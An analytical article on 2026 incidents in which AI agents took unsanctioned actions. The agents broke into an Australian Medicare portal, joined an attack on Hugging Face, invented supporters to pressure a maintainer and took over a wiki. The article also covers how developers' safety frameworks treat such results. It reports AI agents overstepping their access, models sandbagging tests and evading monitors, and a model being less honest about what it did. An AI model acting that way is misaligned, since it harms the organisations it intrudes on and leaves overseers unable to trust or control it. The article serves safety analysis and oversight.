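Nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions involved Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs, for a rate of 21%. The tenth involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested in 35 runs, for a rate of 3%. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that takes unsanctioned actions in 10% of its runs has about a 40% chance of taking none in nine runs.

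AISI attributes some of this to errors in its instructions, which in a number of runs led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case had the mildest effects of the four, but in one respect it is the most worrying, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. It visited a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked access to some of the information it requested, the agent found a way round the restriction.

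The agent reached both public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. Nobody has published what those files contained or exactly how the agent got in. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

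OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, during the review it began after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in an email to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and ordered investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Emails and texts later showed further delays and worries within the government, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

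In most of these incidents, the agent couldn't complete a task in the intended way because the task was broken, the target was unreachable or a website refused its request, so it looked for another way. An agent on a Raspberry Pi runs into similar obstacles all the time, such as locked folders, expired logins and websites that block automated visitors. Most workarounds are harmless, and owners value agents that find them.

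### Why nobody can compare the rates

Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. At face value, AISI's agents misbehaved almost 4,000 times as often, even though most of those 10 runs involved a model that Anthropic had also tested.

| | Anthropic, first review | AISI | OpenAI, ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
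| Runs | 141,006 | 122 | Tens of thousands |
| Runs with an incident | 6 | 10 | About 700 |
| Share of runs | 0.004% | 8% | A few per cent at most |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in some tests | Open on purpose | Blocked, but agents got through |
| What counts as an incident | Breaking into a real organisation | Any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, even if it failed | Joining the attack on Hugging Face |

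Some of the gap comes from how AISI and Anthropic counted. Anthropic's three incidents took place in six runs, so counting runs, as AISI does, doubles Anthropic's rate. AISI also included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Anthropic might therefore not have counted AISI's most serious case, the malicious change that the maintainer rejected.

The number of runs in the comparison matters even more. Anthropic counted 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, far more than the runs in which it had a working connection and was stuck on its task. If only 100 runs met that description, six incidents would be a rate of 6%, close to AISI's. Anthropic's second search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. This rate was lower because the wider search included a great deal of work that had nothing to do with hacking,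 not because the models had become safer.

Anthropic later simulated Mythos 5's situation, with a misconfigured challenge that the model could solve only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This suggests that the rate in the first review was tiny mostly because models were seldom in such a situation, and that it is a poor measure of how they behave when they are.

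AISI's 8% is also less certain than it looks. If all 122 runs had been independent, the 95% range would be about 4% to 15%. But they weren't fully independent, since some agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left for them.

None of these rates applies to a customer's agent, because all three organisations had removed safeguards that normally come with the product. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. Anthropic calculates that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The companies made both estimates themselves, afterwards. There is no rate for the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI hasn't published how many similar research tasks its agents carried out without trouble.

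### Real defenders, and the cases nobody reports

Unlike the controlled tests, these incidents show how real people and companies responded. Jamieson O'Reilly had objected that the targets in Palisade's replication tests were too soft, but some real targets were soft too. Claude got into the three organisations in Anthropic's first review with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed, and neither had the Australian government.

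Other defenders did well. PyPI's automatic checks removed Mythos 5's program after about an hour. The open-source maintainer rejected the malicious change despite the invented supporters, and a member of the public who received a suspicious file from one of AISI's agents opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI warns that several cases were close calls because the outcome depended on somebody being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

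The incidents also exposed gaps in the tests. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It created one only after its models had met that situation by accident.

We can't tell from these incidents how many others there have been. Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January, and might not have found it then if METR hadn't requested transcripts. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki in May and used it to collaborate on their tasks. They also set up an account that imitated the administrator's name. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September.

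Most of these cases are known because an organisation was monitoring its systems or had kept transcripts it could search later. Shlegeris's broken desktop is known only because he posted about it. A criminal who runs an open-weight model has no reason to report what it does, and a hobbyist may never find out that their agent got into someone else's server.

Even the published accounts come mostly from the organisations responsible. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact anything that wasn't already public. Their investigation did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They had about 1,300 transcripts, all so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR wants much more access for future investigations, including the ability to run the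 models involved, interview staff and check the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a step towards this, as it provides eight weeks of access at first and allows employees to share confidential information.

### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Many news reports described these agents as rogue. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks the word hides the human decisions behind the incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm. Techdirt similarly complains that the word describes software as if it were a person.

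Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is more concerned that, across the incidents, agents from several developers took unauthorised routes whenever those routes looked useful. He points out that the developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this and still haven't managed it.

Mitchell's explanation works well for Anthropic's tests, in which the model was told to break into something and given no limits on where it could look. It works less well for AISI's. Those agents were also told to hack, but only a simulated network, and nobody asked them to invent people and pressure a volunteer. The explanation doesn't cover the Medicare case at all, since that agent's task was to look up statistics. Hobbhahn is right that there is a pattern to explain, but "rogue" is a poor name for it because it suggests an agent with aims of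 its own. The investigators found agents pursuing their assigned tasks with too little regard for anything else. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, uses the word more narrowly, defining a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one. The Hugging Face attack a few weeks later partly fit that description, since hundreds of agents were cooperating on a project that OpenAI's security leaders knew nothing about. But OpenAI had launched those agents and was supplying their computing power, and many of them stopped on 12 July when their runs ended. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to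 copy itself out of its test machines. No agent in any of these incidents is known to have kept itself running independently.

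## How developers turn test results into decisions

The companies that train these models also decide whether to release them. According to METR's *Updates*, eight companies had published policies by February 2025 that set out in advance which test results would change that decision. The eight included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

These policies are built around capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model might be able to do, and comes with a test for it and a list of what the company must do if the model can do it. The owner of the Raspberry Pi could set one too, by deciding to remove the agent's root access if it ever gets past the router's rules in a test. Writing the rule down early means nobody has to invent it in the week of a launch, when a delay is most expensive.

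### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each ability it tracks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
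| AI research | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or for several months improves models five times as fast as in 2024 |
| Autonomous replication | No threshold | No threshold |

OpenAI begins with automated tests, using a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best harness available. For each test, it chooses beforehand a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for a slower investigation by experts. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

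OpenAI bases its final decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a test score alone doesn't settle it. According to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model has it. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't show that the model was under it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, originally tied its thresholds to numbered sets of safeguards. One set, ASL-3, combines stronger protection against theft of the model's weights with stronger filters against misuse. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical analysis, the 2024 rewrite said only that cyber ability would "require significant investigation".

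In version 3, the threshold for AI research is AI that achieves two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. After readers found the wording ambiguous, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that AI capabilities as a whole must advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Experiments also need computing power, so doubling productivity could speed up progress by much less than a factor of two.

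### Where autonomous replication went

The early policies treated autonomous replication as a danger in its own right. Anthropic's first version made it a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0, in October 2024, reduced it to a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require those safeguards, and version 3.0, in February 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In April 2025, OpenAI split its "model autonomy" category. AI self-improvement got full thresholds, while replication became a "research category", which OpenAI studies but no longer delays releases over.

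OpenAI's reason was that the threat models for replication were "not yet sufficiently mature". Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or irreparable. Anthropic gave a more general reason for rewriting its policy in 2024, saying that a year of working with it had shown a need for more flexibility.

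*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that, apart from a passing note on replication, the 2024 version ignored the possibility that a model might copy its own weights out. The first version had aimed to prevent both escape by the model and theft by people, but the 2024 version covered only theft.

OpenAI's reason was fair in April 2025, when AISI had just published RepliBench and nobody had tested replication together with a break-in. It has become weaker since, because Palisade has tested the two together. Anthropic dropped the threshold in the same month it released Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's tests. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's researchers warned that small models might soon spread across household devices.

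The companies' better defence is that replication mainly makes other dangers worse, so guarding against those dangers also covers much of the risk from replication. An agent that spreads by breaking into computers needs cyber ability, which OpenAI still tracks, so OpenAI's definition of the research category leaves out any harm that relies on a tracked ability. But an agent that rents its servers with money from ordinary fraud might need very little hacking, and no threshold in OpenAI's framework would delay the release of a model that could do this.

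Such an agent might also never do enough damage to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI could therefore accept that researchers can now measure replication and still decline to track it.

### GPT-6 Astra, from test to release

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI hadn't shown that Astra had this ability, but it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

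In June, a security alert did not stop the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that new monitoring rules give staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert about a likely serious violation is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

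OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

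Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. One attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The other started from an ordinary user account and gained root access.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the published evidence covers only a few products, so OpenAI had to use judgement to extrapolate. The conclusion is more credible because it required the company to restrict its own product, although a reputation for extraordinary skill also has some advertising value.

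OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme. The general version was trained to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers can pause or stop a task. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security.

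In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried five such prompts on Astra would have a 36% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915⁵). The other layers of protection therefore need to stop many harmful requests that the models don't refuse.

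OpenAI had made a stricter commitment in its framework. If a model reached Critical, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards would be. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra already existed by August 2026, when OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

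OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. The new controls could count as the missing specification, and OpenAI believed they reduced the risk enough for release. But OpenAI wrote the standard itself and decided within four weeks of announcing the problem that it had met that standard.

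OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it tended to behave, which the company's cyber threshold doesn't cover. No new capability threshold was involved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a Wall Street Journal interview that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

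OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a regular process for using such findings. A model has to pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before its release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling them "an aspirational north star" and conceding that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

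### When the tests stop giving an answer

Once a model scores 100%, the test can't show how much more it can do or whether the next model is better. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which was then one of its thresholds. It decided that the model could not, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy made published risk reports a central requirement.

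Outside testers also struggle to get reliable measurements. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary on 26 June 2026, but did not consider its time-horizon figure for the model robust. METR had argued that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was far too short for rogue replication, but without a robust figure, that argument would have meant little for Sol. An evaluator in that position has to rely more on other evidence, such as how the model fails in individual runs and what the developer discloses about it.

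Fixed pass marks also go out of date. Anthropic's first policy measured autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By early 2026 such tasks were too easy for the strongest models, so a company still using the old mark would have learned only that every new model passed.

A model could also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. Sandbagging would only have made Astra look less dangerous, so this doesn't cast doubt on the Critical designation. But it would weaken a future finding that some other model was safely below a threshold. To account for this, OpenAI's framework lets evaluators assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could have scored.

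### Companies marking their own work

Who does the judging matters more when judgement replaces a pass mark. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several lapses. One round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush. The same company had broken the rules, assessed the consequences and relaxed one of the rules, though its reason for the change was reasonable and it deserves credit for publishing the lapses.

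OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and determine for itself that it wasn't meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes in this version of the framework divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily.

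Outsiders now check some of this work. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and for its own Frontier Risk Report it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026, it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI had released Astra seven weeks earlier with a monitoring system modelled on the internal one, so the public learned of these weaknesses only after the decision to release it. AISI's finding that Astra carried out unrequested supply chain attacks also came out after that decision, 25 days into the release.

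These reviewers depend on the companies they review. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its work. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises independent testing only when it considers the testing warranted and the testing is "available and feasible". Anthropic has gone somewhat further. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers.

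Checks before release would also miss some dangers. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### What the European code adds

Outsiders can also hold companies to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the code, and it also serves as the safety framework that a California law requires. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI must also document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that justification.

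The governance framework makes loss of control a separate category, which restores part of what OpenAI removed as a condition for release in 2025. The highest of its three tiers describes a model that works independently for long periods and can hide from monitoring. One example is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people try to stop it, which is close to METR's description of rogue replication. But OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement, and gives no test score that would place a model in any of them.
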